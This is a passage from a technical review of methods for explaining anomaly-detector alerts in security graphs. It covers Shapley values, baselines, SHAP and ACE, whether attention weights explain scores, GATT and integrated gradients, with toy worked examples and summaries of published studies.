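Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce when an account's score is the maximum of its edge scores. Suppose the alert threshold is 4.0 and an account's two most unusual edges score 6.1 and 5.8. Without the first edge, the account would still score 5.8, so the alert would remain. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network*, Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami work with a detector of attacks on water plants that similarly takes the highest score among all the sensors. They select the highest-scoring sensors, add some of their neighbours in the graph, and search for a small change to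 those sensors' readings that would make the detector's output normal. The changes affected fewer than 6% of the sensors.

A KAIROS alert covers a queue of time windows, and KAIROS multiplies their scores. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easy to divide among the windows. If three windows score 2, 2 and 8, the product is 32, and the third window accounts for 60% of its logarithm. Dividing a window's score among its events is harder because an event counts only if its error is well above the window's mean. Deleting one event shifts the mean, which can bring other events into the calculation or drop them from it. It probably makes most sense for an analyst to start with the alert, then look at the window that contributed most, then an event in that window, and then that event's context.

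### The event type that occurred

A detector that predicts event types assigns each type a probability, and software written for classifiers often explains the most probable type by default. In an alert, that is usually a type of event that didn't happen. The table adds two event types to the invented alert in which bash connected to an outside address.

| Event type | Probability without the libc edge | Probability with it |
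|---|---|---|
| Connects (observed) | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Sends | 0.450 | 0.760 |
| Receives | 0.503 | 0.193 |

An explanation of "sends", the edge type the model rates most probable, would feature the libc edge prominently. But that edge has no effect on the score, which is −ln 0.0474 = 3.05 in both columns (the table rounds the probability to 0.047). The analyst would learn why the model gave a high probability to bash sending data, when the question was why it gave a low probability to bash connecting.

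### The largest error need not be the cause

Detectors that rebuild their input have an error for each feature, and the largest error can fall on a feature that did not change. Suppose that an account normally reads 10 files from 5 folders a day, and that a simple linear model has learned the ratio of two files per folder. A thief then uses the account to read 5 extra files from the same folders. The model can only rebuild pairs in the learned ratio, and the closest such pair to 15 files and 5 folders is 14 and 7. The error is therefore 1 for files and 2 for folders, although only the number of files changed.

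| Feature | Observed | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Folders | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The score is 5, and four-fifths of it falls on the number of folders, which was the same as on any other day.

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) measured how often the largest reconstruction error falls on the wrong feature, using a car dataset with 11 features. Each of 957 trials replaced one value with the highest value of that feature in the test data. In one trial, the false value was the car's weight, but the largest error was in the engine size. The altered feature had the largest error in 31.6% of trials and the largest Shapley value in 48.4%, still less than half.

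Correlated features can mislead Shapley values too. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second. As the attack grew, the probability that a test based on Shapley values also flagged the first sensor approached one. The two readings had become implausible as a pair, and Shapley values divide that joint implausibility between both sensors. A test using only the first sensor's reading wrongly flagged it at a constant, much lower rate. But testing each reading alone would miss the thief in the file example if 15 files and 5 folders were each ordinary numbers.

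*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) states that finding the anomalous features rigorously requires a causal or physical model of the system, which is rarely available. Without one, the score in the file example gives no reason to prefer one correction over another, since reading 10 files or opening 7.5 folders would each have removed the anomaly.

### What stands for normal

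Saying that the number of files raised the score requires another record for comparison, called a baseline. We can calculate Shapley values by changing the baseline record into the observed one, one feature at a time, and averaging each feature's effect over every possible order. In the example, the score is (files − 2 × folders)²/5. The table shows how the same score of 5 is divided between files and folders under four baselines, each with a score of 0, which means perfectly normal.

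| Baseline | Files, folders | Share of files | Share of folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | +15 | −10 |
| The account's usual day | 10, 5 | +5 | 0 |
| Nearest normal record | 14, 7 | +1 | +4 |
| Average of all accounts | 16, 8 | −1 | +6 |

The second row gives the right answer here because the thief's extra files are a change from this account's usual day. Using the nearest normal record as the baseline reproduces the raw errors, including their mistake. Using the company average gives the explanation that the account opened too few folders. All four rows are calculated correctly, so an explanation that doesn't state its baseline is incomplete.

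Takeishi and Kawahara compared baselines on several datasets, including one that has ten numerical features per record and contains attacks by users trying to gain administrator rights. In one test they altered a single feature of a normal record, and in another they used real attacks. The figures below are for a detector that scores by reconstruction error. A method gets 1 if the right feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, while a random order gets about 0.29.

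| Comparison | Altered records | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw errors) | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Average of the training data | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Eight cluster centres | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Eight nearest normal records | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Lowest score the other features can produce | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The cluster-centre and nearest-record rows use the same algorithm, so the difference between 0.30 and 0.85 comes from the baseline alone. The last row is Takeishi and Kawahara's proposal, which keeps some features at their observed values and adjusts the rest to find the lowest score nearby. It did well here, but with another type of detector it got only 0.56 on the altered records. The results for real attacks are less certain because nobody knew the true causes, so Takeishi and Kawahara used the feature that differed most between attacks and normal records instead.

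Normal activity often comes in several kinds, and the explanation for an anomaly depends on which kind it is compared with. Suppose a server is busy by day and quiet by night, and heavy traffic at 3 a.m. triggers an alert. The hour is unusual compared with a normal day, while the amount of traffic is unusual compared with a normal night. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, accept both explanations as valid if the two baselines are equally near and equally normal. They group the training data into clusters, draw examples from each, and use the example nearest to the anomaly as the baseline. An analyst would probably want to see both comparisons.

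Whether an explanation can show missing activity also depends on the baseline. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the observed value and the baseline, so an edge that is absent from both gets exactly zero. A baseline of zero would therefore hide the fact that the intruder turned off the web server's log, whereas a normal example that includes the log entries would reveal it. Deleting edges from a provenance graph may also introduce a new abnormality. For example, deleting the edge from nginx leaves bash with no parent process. Replacing nginx with a usual parent, such as the remote login service, would be a fairer comparison.

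Methods that draw their baseline at random from the training data can give a different explanation each time. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) instead chose baseline records similar to the anomaly, giving more weight to the features that matter most to the model. This reduced the variability of explanations by about 38% on average across several energy datasets, though more consistent explanations aren't necessarily more accurate.

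### SHAP for autoencoders, and ACE

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains the badly rebuilt features one at a time. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and the version used here needs only the model's inputs and outputs, plus a background set of records as the baseline. The method lists the features with the largest errors, typically enough to cover 80% of the total error, and calculates which other features influenced each rebuilt value. It then separates the influences that pushed the rebuilt value away from the true one from those that pulled it closer.

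In one example, a healthy 30-year-old is prescribed a large amount of a painkiller, and the network reconstructs a much smaller amount. The patient's age, his health and a prescription five days earlier all lowered the reconstructed amount, moving it away from the true one, while a recent car accident raised it. This is more informative than "drug amount: large error". But the size of each influence comes from the reconstructed amount, and the observed amount only determines which direction counts as contributing to the anomaly.

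Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial records in which one feature was the sum of two others. They altered the sum and built several autoencoders by hand. Depending on the design, the error appeared in the sum or in one of the other two features. The method found all three related features in all but seven of 5,000 anomalies, and a larger background set fixed those seven. This is a good result for finding a broken relationship, but an analyst can't tell from a list of all three features which one changed. In a user study, experts at a car manufacturer received explanations for 114 suspicious warranty claims. The four experts the researchers interviewed found the explanations helpful, especially for complicated claims, but the study didn't compare them with experts who saw only the errors.

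*ACE* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2019) explains the total score. It samples records close to the anomaly, scores them and fits a linear model to the scores, then multiplies each feature's weight by its value. LIME ranks features by weight alone, so it can overlook a feature with a weight of 0.01 and a value of 1,000, even though that feature adds 10 to the score.

They tested ACE on the CERT insider threat data, which are synthetic logs from a fictitious organisation. Each record counted one user's web visits, uploads and downloads in four parts of a day, which made twelve features. On three days when known malicious activity involved a single feature, ACE was closer to the right answer than LIME or the raw errors. Three days are too few to show how often it would fail. In Takeishi and Kawahara's later test on the administrator-rights attacks, with the detector in the table above, ACE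 got 0.86 on altered records and 0.80 on real attacks, about the same as the better baselines.

ACE converts its products into percentages with a function that reduces negative values to nearly zero but gives 0.69 for a product of exactly zero. If one of twelve features had a product of 5 and the other eleven had products of zero, those eleven would together still receive about 60%. For the same reason, a yes-or-no feature recorded as 0 always gets the same share. In a test on Android malware, Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded "no" as −1, so that the absence of a feature could count.

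More recent work also explains the total error. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) applies SHAP to event logs. The features correspond to elements of a diagram of the permitted process, so an analyst can look up the step involved. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) addresses attackers who replay old nuclear reactor signals to hide what is happening. It explains the error over a ten-second window by replacing each signal with its baseline behaviour. These methods work on tables and signals. To use them on a heterogeneous graph, someone would still have to define a normal replacement for an edge.

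### Equal scores for different kinds of entity

A process and a file that both score 3.0 may not be equally unusual. *ARES* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and found that reconstruction errors for normal examples varied a great deal between digits. An error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. A single threshold therefore produces false alarms for the difficult digits and misses anomalies among the easy ones. *ARES* corrects for this by finding the training examples most similar to an input and subtracting their median error from the input's error.

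The same is probably true to some degree in security graphs, where processes behave in more varied ways than most files, but the results from digits don't tell us how large the differences are. Suppose normal processes have a median score of 1.5 and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) of 0.5, while normal files have a median of 0.5 and an interquartile range of 0.25. A score of 3.0 is then 3 interquartile ranges above the median for a process and 10 above it for a file. The detector that Shi and colleagues use rescales each sensor's error this way before taking the maximum. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) builds the adjustment into the score, using a model that also estimates how much each rebuilt value normally varies.

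Scores based on probabilities have a common meaning if the probabilities are accurate. A score of 3.0 then means that the event type had about a 5% chance in its context, whatever entities are involved. A network trained on few examples of a rare relation may give less accurate probabilities, so it is worth checking the scores separately for each type. An alert could also state the rank directly, as in "higher than 199 of 200 normal sockets". This is easier to understand than 3.0 and shows how little normal data there is for some types.

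### Unusual or malicious

All of these methods explain why something is unusual, but not whether it is an attack. Sipple and Youssef describe the explanation as a set of symptoms that an algorithm can produce, and leave the diagnosis to an expert who knows the system. The symptoms may also come from the data itself, as in the choice-modelling work, where an anomaly can be a coding error or a real but rare combination of circumstances.

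Zhang and colleagues applied ACE to network traffic. For one suspicious address, the largest contribution to the anomaly score came from the length of an incoming connection, which was unusually long but harmless. The number of ports was also among the large contributions, and it led the researchers to an unlabelled port scan. An analyst who had checked only the largest contribution would have closed the alert and missed the scan. The security expert the researchers consulted recommended finding a way to separate several anomalies at the same address. Scoring each connection separately would probably have separated these two, but it would also have produced more alerts.

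## Reading attention weights as an explanation

SHAP and ACE have to run the detector many times on altered records. Using attention takes less computation because the network already computes a weight for every neighbour while computing the score. Software only has to store and display these weights, without choosing a baseline or sampling at random. Wang and colleagues concluded from HAN's learned weights that the network had "potentially good interpretability".

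Security researchers also read attention weights as explanations. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) trains a two-layer graph attention network on benign provenance graphs and describes attention weights as building up among connected anomalous nodes and decreasing among benign ones. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which studies attacks on sensor systems, the sensor with the highest total attention in one attack was the one the attackers had compromised. If weights always behaved like this, an analyst could trace an alert to the intruder by following the edges with the highest weights.

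### From many weights to one number per edge

The network in the invented alert has one layer and one set of weights, so each edge has a single weight. Libc gets 0.6, and nginx and the password file get 0.2 each. Real networks compute attention in several layers, often with several heads (parallel sets of weights) in each, so someone has to choose how to combine these weights into one number per edge.

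*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that attention weights in graph models are usually averaged over heads and layers. Averaging can hide differences between heads. If one head gives nginx a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5. Each head also transforms messages in its own way, so equal weights in two heads can have different effects.

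HAN's meta-path weights β are the same for every alert from a graph, so a bar chart of them can't show what was odd about any one alert. Multiplying β by a neighbour's weight α gives a number specific to the node. If the meta-path user-host-user has a β of 0.7 and a colleague's account has an α of 0.3 within it, the colleague's share is 0.21. This number still doesn't show which host connects the two accounts.

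With several layers, multiplying weights along a path makes more sense than averaging them over layers. Suppose that nginx reads a configuration file and then starts bash, and that in both layers of a two-layer network the file has a weight of 0.9 at nginx and nginx has a weight of 0.2 at bash. The file's message reaches bash only through nginx, so its weight along that path is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Averaging over layers gives the file's edge 0.9 and the nginx edge 0.2, which makes the file look far more important than nginx to the score at bash.

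### What a weight leaves out

Even in the one-layer example, the libc edge has the highest attention weight but adds nothing to z, while the nginx edge adds −3. An edge's contribution is its weight a multiplied by its message's effect v. Reading the weights as an explanation therefore assumes that the effects are about equal, and here they range from −15 to 0.

The weight a is the sensitivity of z to the message v. If v changes by a small amount, z changes by a times that amount. The large weight on libc means that z would change a lot if libc's message were different, for example because an attacker had replaced the library. That is useful to know about the model, but the analyst wants to know how the actual messages affected z.

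Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a message made the event look more or less normal. Suppose the password file had an effect of +5 instead of −5. Then z would be 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, the score would be 1.31, and there would be no alert, but the attention weights would be the same.

In language models, too, attention weights can be nearly the same for opposite outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to use it. When the models were under strong pressure to produce the word, the share of attention on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 in cases where they used it and 0.012 where they avoided it.

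So far, the calculations for the invented alert have kept the other weights fixed. A softmax makes the weights sum to one, so if the network recomputed them without the libc edge, the weights for nginx and the password file would each rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Then z would be 1 − 7.5 − 2.5 = −9, and the score would rise from 3.05 to 9.00. By this calculation, the libc edge lowered the score by taking weight that would otherwise have gone to suspicious events.

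There is good evidence that trained networks use attention like this. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) studies BERT, a language model that puts very large weights on the marker separating two passages. The paper measures the length of each message vector before and after weighting in 992 Wikipedia sequences. The vectors from the separator were short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so little information came through. This supports an earlier idea that BERT attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect.

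They also found that common words tended to have short message vectors, while the attention weights had almost no relation to how common a word was. If security networks do the same, the weight of a file as common as libc is likely to mislead an analyst. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend looking at the length of the weighted message instead of the weight. In the invented alert, the lengths are 3 for nginx, 1 for the password file and 0 for libc. This is the right order, but a length doesn't show the direction of the effect.

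### The debate over attention

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights are explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative and finding diagnoses in hospital notes, mainly using recurrent networks, which read text word by word.

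In one comparison, attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Simpler networks that process each word separately before averaging had much higher correlations, about 0.65 on both datasets.

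Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent networks do worse because they mix information between words before applying attention, so a weight on one word may reflect its neighbours instead. A graph network with several layers has the same problem. After one layer, the vector for nginx already contains information from its configuration file, so a second-layer weight on nginx applies to both.

They also searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the network's attention was on the word "waste", but moving it to "was" gave the same prediction. The invented alert allows the same trick:

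| Context edge | Original weight | Contribution to z | Alternative weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nginx executes bash | 0.2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| bash reads /etc/passwd | 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 | −4 |
| bash reads libc | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both sets of weights give z = −3 and a score of 3.05, but under the alternative weights nginx plays no part.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternatives. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, and no such component had produced the alternative weights, which were set separately for each text. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

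In their own, more demanding tests, they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. The networks managed this, but their weights couldn't move as far from the originals as in the earlier search. They then gave the weights to a simple model that looked at each word in isolation. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this model's F1 score (which combines precision and the share of cases found) was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original network's weights and 0.503 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, although on one of the four datasets the alternatives did just as well.

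Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. On one set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they saw no point in explaining a prediction by something that affected it so little. The same doubt applies to HAN, which lost at most 2.8 points with equal meta-path weights.

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but advise caution to anyone looking for faithful ones. Plausibility alone is a risk in a SOC, because an analyst who sees a heavy weight on the edge to the password file will find it convincing whether or not that edge affected the score.

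Neither side's tests would detect the libc problem. Shuffling the weights in the invented alert can change the score greatly (swapping those of libc and nginx raises it to 9.00), yet the largest weight is on an edge that contributes nothing to the score.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why attention should be used as an explanation when saliency methods are designed to measure how inputs affect the output. Attention weights take little computation to obtain, but that is a weak reason to prefer them for the few alerts that an analyst examines closely.

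Attention may not even help people the way its supporters hope. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) limited its human study to tasks where attention weights correlate well with importance, and still concluded that explanations based on attention didn't work for increasing trust and reliance. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) points out that the study didn't test faithfulness. Greater trust is also a doubtful goal in a SOC, where practitioners already worry about relying too much on tools.

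### The same ranking for every process

Graph networks bring a difficulty of their own. The graph attention network (GAT), which HAN uses within each meta-path, computes a raw attention value for node i and neighbour j as

e(i, j) = LeakyReLU( cᵢ + dⱼ )

where cᵢ depends only on the node, dⱼ depends only on the neighbour, and LeakyReLU is a function that always increases. A neighbour with a higher d therefore always gets a higher weight, whichever node is receiving the message. Brody and Alon (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, call this static attention.

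If libc ranks above the password file for bash, it does so for every other process that reads both, at least within the same layer and head. The ranking depends only on the two files, not on the alert. Brody and Alon's replacement, GATv2, reorders the operations so that the ranking can depend on the receiving node. HGT also allows this because it takes the product of source and target vectors.

GATv2 outperformed GAT on the benchmarks in the paper that introduced it, but its more flexible attention isn't necessarily easier to understand. Magister and Liò chose static attention for their network because a single ranking of neighbours is simpler to interpret. That simplicity has limited value for an analyst, because a ranking that is the same for every process can't show why a particular process raised an alert.

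### GATT and the computation tree

Shin and colleagues argue that attention on graphs has a bad reputation partly because researchers average it. Their method, GATT, follows the computation tree instead. The tree has the node to explain at its root, the neighbours that send it messages in the last layer below it, their own neighbours below them, and so on. The same edge can appear in several places. For each appearance, GATT multiplies the edge's weight by all the later weights on the way to the root, then adds up the results:

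GATT(edge) = Σ over appearances ( weight of the edge × product of the later weights on the path )

In their example, a two-layer network uses the edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, once in each layer. The edge has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer and 0.9 in the first, but the first-layer message then passes through node 27's connection to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The total is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas averaging the two layers gives 0.575.

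The method was tested on 100 nodes from each of seven datasets of citations and web pages. Each test set one edge's raw attention value to zero before the softmax and measured how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. This weakens an edge without deleting it. The table shows the results for two-layer networks on Cora, a citation dataset. The correlations are between an edge's attribution and the fall in confidence. The last two columns show how well the attribution separates edges that change the predicted class from those that don't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

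| Network | Correlation, GATT | Correlation, average | Class changes, GATT | Class changes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| SuperGAT, mixed attention | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| SuperGAT, dot-product attention | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

GATT is clearly better than averaging in every row. In two-layer models, its correlations over the seven datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for GAT, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 for GATv2. Shin and colleagues attribute the gap to GAT's static attention, which makes its weights behave more predictably.

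Both parts of the method raise GATT's correlation, which was 0.86 with three layers on Cora. Leaving out the products lowered it to 0.64, and averaging over the appearances instead of adding them up lowered it to 0.69. GATT also runs up to 58 times as fast as PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to pick out important edges.

The test somewhat favors attention, because it changes attention values and compares the effects with attention weights. An edge with a weight near zero can have almost no effect in this test. The high correlations also come largely from a few strong edges. On Arxiv, the largest dataset, GATT's ordinary correlation for the two-layer GAT was 0.78 but its rank correlation (Kendall's) was only 0.20, so it identified the edges with large effects but ranked the rest poorly.

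A second test is closer to tracing an intrusion. Some nodes in an artificial graph are infected, and the network has to predict how far each other node is from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path between the two. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, GATT scored 0.998 for a three-layer GAT, and averaging scored 0.879. For GATv2, GATT scored 0.863 and averaging scored 0.472. The GATv2's attention was harder to read even though its predictions were more accurate (99.9%, compared with 92.7% for the GAT).

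All of this work concerns classification on graphs without relation types. GATT also uses only attention weights, so it corrects for the route a message takes but still does not account for the message's effect. With one layer, it returns the attention weights unchanged, and in the invented alert it would rank libc first.

### Testing meta-path attention

Jiang and Ding tested meta-path weights directly in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* Over many training runs, their measure, Meta-Path Attention-Explanation Alignment (MP-AEA), compares the weight HAN gives a meta-path with an outside estimate of that meta-path's importance.

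The estimate comes from gradients. For each test node, they calculate how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the features of the nodes in each meta-path view. They add up these responses within each view, convert them into shares that sum to one, and average the shares over all the test nodes. This gives one importance S(Φ) per meta-path and training run. (The gradients follow the rules of MetaXplain, their scheme for applying existing explanation methods one view at a time.) The measure is then

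MP-AEA(Φ) = rank correlation over the runs between β(Φ) and S(Φ)

They used HAN and a variant, HAN-GCN, that replaces attention between neighbours with fixed averaging, so that the meta-path weights are the only attention left. They trained each model 100 times with different random seeds on three datasets, ACM (classifying papers), DBLP (classifying authors) and IMDB (classifying films by genre).

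| Model | Rank correlation | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.87 |
| HAN | Kendall | 0.44 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.70 |
| HAN-GCN | Spearman | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| HAN-GCN | Kendall | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The same architecture can therefore have meta-path weights that follow the gradient estimate closely on one dataset and barely at all on another. On DBLP, the correlation between the two was 0.07 for HAN and 0.79 for HAN-GCN, which removes the attention between neighbours. This is probably because HAN's attention between neighbours can also change how much the model uses a meta-path, and β doesn't show that change. HAN-GCN isn't always better, though, as its correlation on ACM was slightly lower than HAN's.

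Jiang and Ding also set the weights by hand, putting all the attention on one meta-path, then all on the other, then splitting it equally. They compared each version's macro-F1 with that of the learned weights over five runs. On ACM and DBLP, the better meta-path alone scored almost as high as the learned weights, while the worse one alone scored much lower. The meta-paths on DBLP therefore differed a good deal in value, even though HAN's weights there didn't track the gradient estimate.

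The IMDB result for HAN-GCN is more surprising. The learned weights went almost entirely to one meta-path, but an equal split performed better. This combination also had the highest correlation in the table, 0.96, so the weights closely matched what the model relied on, as measured by gradients. The model simply relied too heavily on one meta-path. In security, a faithful chart of such weights could show an auditor that a detector ignores a kind of connection, but that connection might still be useful for detection.

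The high correlations need careful interpretation because, as Jiang and Ding note, the measure captures consistency, not necessarily correctness. Suppose a model has two meta-paths, and over three runs the attention weights of one are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 while its importance, estimated from gradients, is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation would be 1, even though this meta-path ranked first by attention and second by gradients in every run.

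The estimate isn't independent of attention either. HAN multiplies each view by β before adding the views together, so the gradient through each view contains β as a factor. This arithmetic alone should produce some correlation, especially in HAN-GCN, which has no other attention weights to disturb it. The near-zero correlation on DBLP is therefore more informative than the 0.96 on IMDB. Gradients can also mislead in the same way as attention. In the invented alert, the gradient of z with respect to each message's effect is the attention weight itself, so the two would match exactly and both would rank libc first.

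Each dataset has only two meta-paths, whose weights sum to one, so a single correlation describes both. A security graph could easily have ten, which gives the weights more ways to be misleading. The importance estimates are averages over a whole dataset, so even a perfect result wouldn't justify using β to explain a single alert. The three graphs contain only academic or film data, so we can't tell from them whether a login detector would behave more like DBLP or IMDB.

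### Showing attention to an analyst

*Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions, but Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are highly explainable with the right calculation. Their results support that conclusion much better for GAT than for newer kinds of attention, so a SOC has to test its own detector.

A useful test is to remove the edge with the largest weight and see whether the score falls more than it does after removing a random one. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies a similar test to a model designed so that its output is a sum of separate parts. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one, though the effect was weaker on another dataset. The invented detector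 would fail this test because, if it recomputed its weights, removing nginx would lower the score from 3.05 to 0.83, but removing libc would raise it to 9.00.

Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones tests whether the detector depends on them. If it works just as well with equal weights, there is no reason to show the learned ones. Retraining with a few different seeds shows whether the same edges get the highest weights for the same alert.

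Checking the weights against known facts about the system is less conclusive. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* compares attention edges with known dependencies between devices and warns of a false sense of security about whether the model is working correctly. An attention edge that matches a real dependency makes an explanation plausible, but the model may still have based the score on something else.

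If a detector passes the removal test and needs its learned weights, attention can help an analyst decide which logs to open first. It shouldn't be given as the reason for an alert or cited in an incident report as evidence of a cause. If a detector fails, its weights can still be useful to the engineers who maintain it. For example, a weight of 0.6 on libc is a good reason to check how the model handles common files.

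The label on an attention weight should describe what the number measures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* calls attention a "routing signal", and *Graph Neural Networks for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) treats it as a proxy for information flow, not a definitive sign of causal influence. "Importance", "reason" and "contribution" all overstate what the weight measures. For the invented alert, a fair label would be: "Weight the model gave to earlier events: libc 60%, nginx 20%, password file 20%. A high weight does not mean that the event raised the score." A chart of meta-path weights needs a different note: "These weights describe the whole model and are the same for every alert."

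## Attributing a score to edges and features

An attention weight shows how heavily the network weighted a message. To find out how much the message raised the score, we can remove it and recalculate the score. Attribution methods either do this by running the detector on altered input or use calculus to estimate how the score would change. Some need only the score, while others need access to every layer of the network. Running times range from hundredths of a second to more than ten minutes per explanation.

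Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2021 for classifiers on graphs with a single relation type. The versions for heterogeneous graphs build on them.

### Removing one edge at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, removes each edge in turn and records how far the score falls. In the invented alert, we can remove an edge by setting its message to zero and leaving the attention weights unchanged. Without the nginx edge, z is 1 − 1 = 0 and the score drops from 3.05 to 0.69, so there is no alert. Without the password-file edge, z is −2 and the score is 2.13, still just over the threshold. Removing the libc edge does not change the score.

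Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on a vendor's closed product if the product accepts an edited graph. It takes one model run per edge, plus one for the original score.

The results depend on how the software removes an edge. If it deletes the edge from the input and the network recomputes the attention weights, libc gets an attribution of −5.95 instead of 0. Both numbers are correct, but an explanation should state which one it shows.

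Occlusion can also miss edges that duplicate each other. Suppose bash had instead read two copies of the account list, each contributing −3 to z, and nothing else had happened. The score would be 5.01. Removing either copy would lower it to 2.13, which is still high enough to trigger the alert, so an analyst looking for the edge that caused the alert would find none.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

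A gradient measures how the score responds to a very small change. To get an edge's gradient, the software multiplies the edge's message by a weight ω, set to 1, and calculates how fast the score changes as ω changes. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all edges, so this method takes the least computation, but it requires the model's code and parameters.

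In the invented alert, s = −ln p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p) = −0.95. Multiplying this slope by the contributions of −3 and −1 gives 2.86 for nginx and 0.95 for the password file. This method is often called gradient times input, or here gradient times message. Using only the gradient with respect to the message would rank libc first, because that gradient is proportional to the attention weight.

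The two attributions add up to 3.81, which is more than the whole score, because the calculation uses a slope of 0.95 all the way back to an empty context. The curve flattens as the event becomes more likely, and at z = 1, where there are no messages, the slope is only 0.27. Gradients can also underestimate an effect. If the software explained the probability p instead of the score, the slope at z = −3 would be only 0.045, and nginx would seem to have lowered p by 0.14, although removing the edge raises p by 0.45.

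Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the observed input. Here the path scales all the messages up together from zero to full strength, and the score rises by 2.74, from 0.31 to 3.05. At every point on the path, nginx has three times the effect of the password file, so it gets three-quarters of the rise.

| Context edge | Fall in score when removed | Gradient × message | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
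|---|---|---|---|---|
| nginx executes bash | 2.36 | 2.86 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| bash reads /etc/passwd | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| bash reads libc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.28 | 3.81 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

(Rounding accounts for the missing 0.01 in the last two columns.) All four methods give the same ranking, and their values differ only because of the curve that turns z into the score s. If they explained z instead, each would give −3, −1 and 0. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that these kinds of attribution coincide for a network with one linear layer.

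Adding layers can also make the gradient inaccurate, because a message can cross the same edge more than once. In a two-layer network on an undirected graph, a message can go from bash to libc and back, so its effect scales with ω². At ω = 1 the slope of ω² is 2, but removing the edge lowers ω² by only 1, so the gradient overestimates the effect of its removal by a factor of two.

Choosing a baseline is another difficulty for integrated gradients. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) varied the edge weights of a citation graph at random by up to 0.5 and checked how well each explanation predicted the change in output. The error was 0.21 for integrated gradients with an edgeless graph as the baseline, 0.004 with random edge weights as the baseline, and 0.0007 for plain gradients. They argue that a graph without edges is too far from any meaningful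 input. The test favours plain gradients, though, because it only examines behaviour near the observed graph. An analyst who asks how a score rose from ordinary to alarming is asking about a larger change to the graph.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value averages an edge's effect over every order in which the edges could be added. For n edges, it is

φ(e) = Σ over S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( s(S with e) − s(S) )

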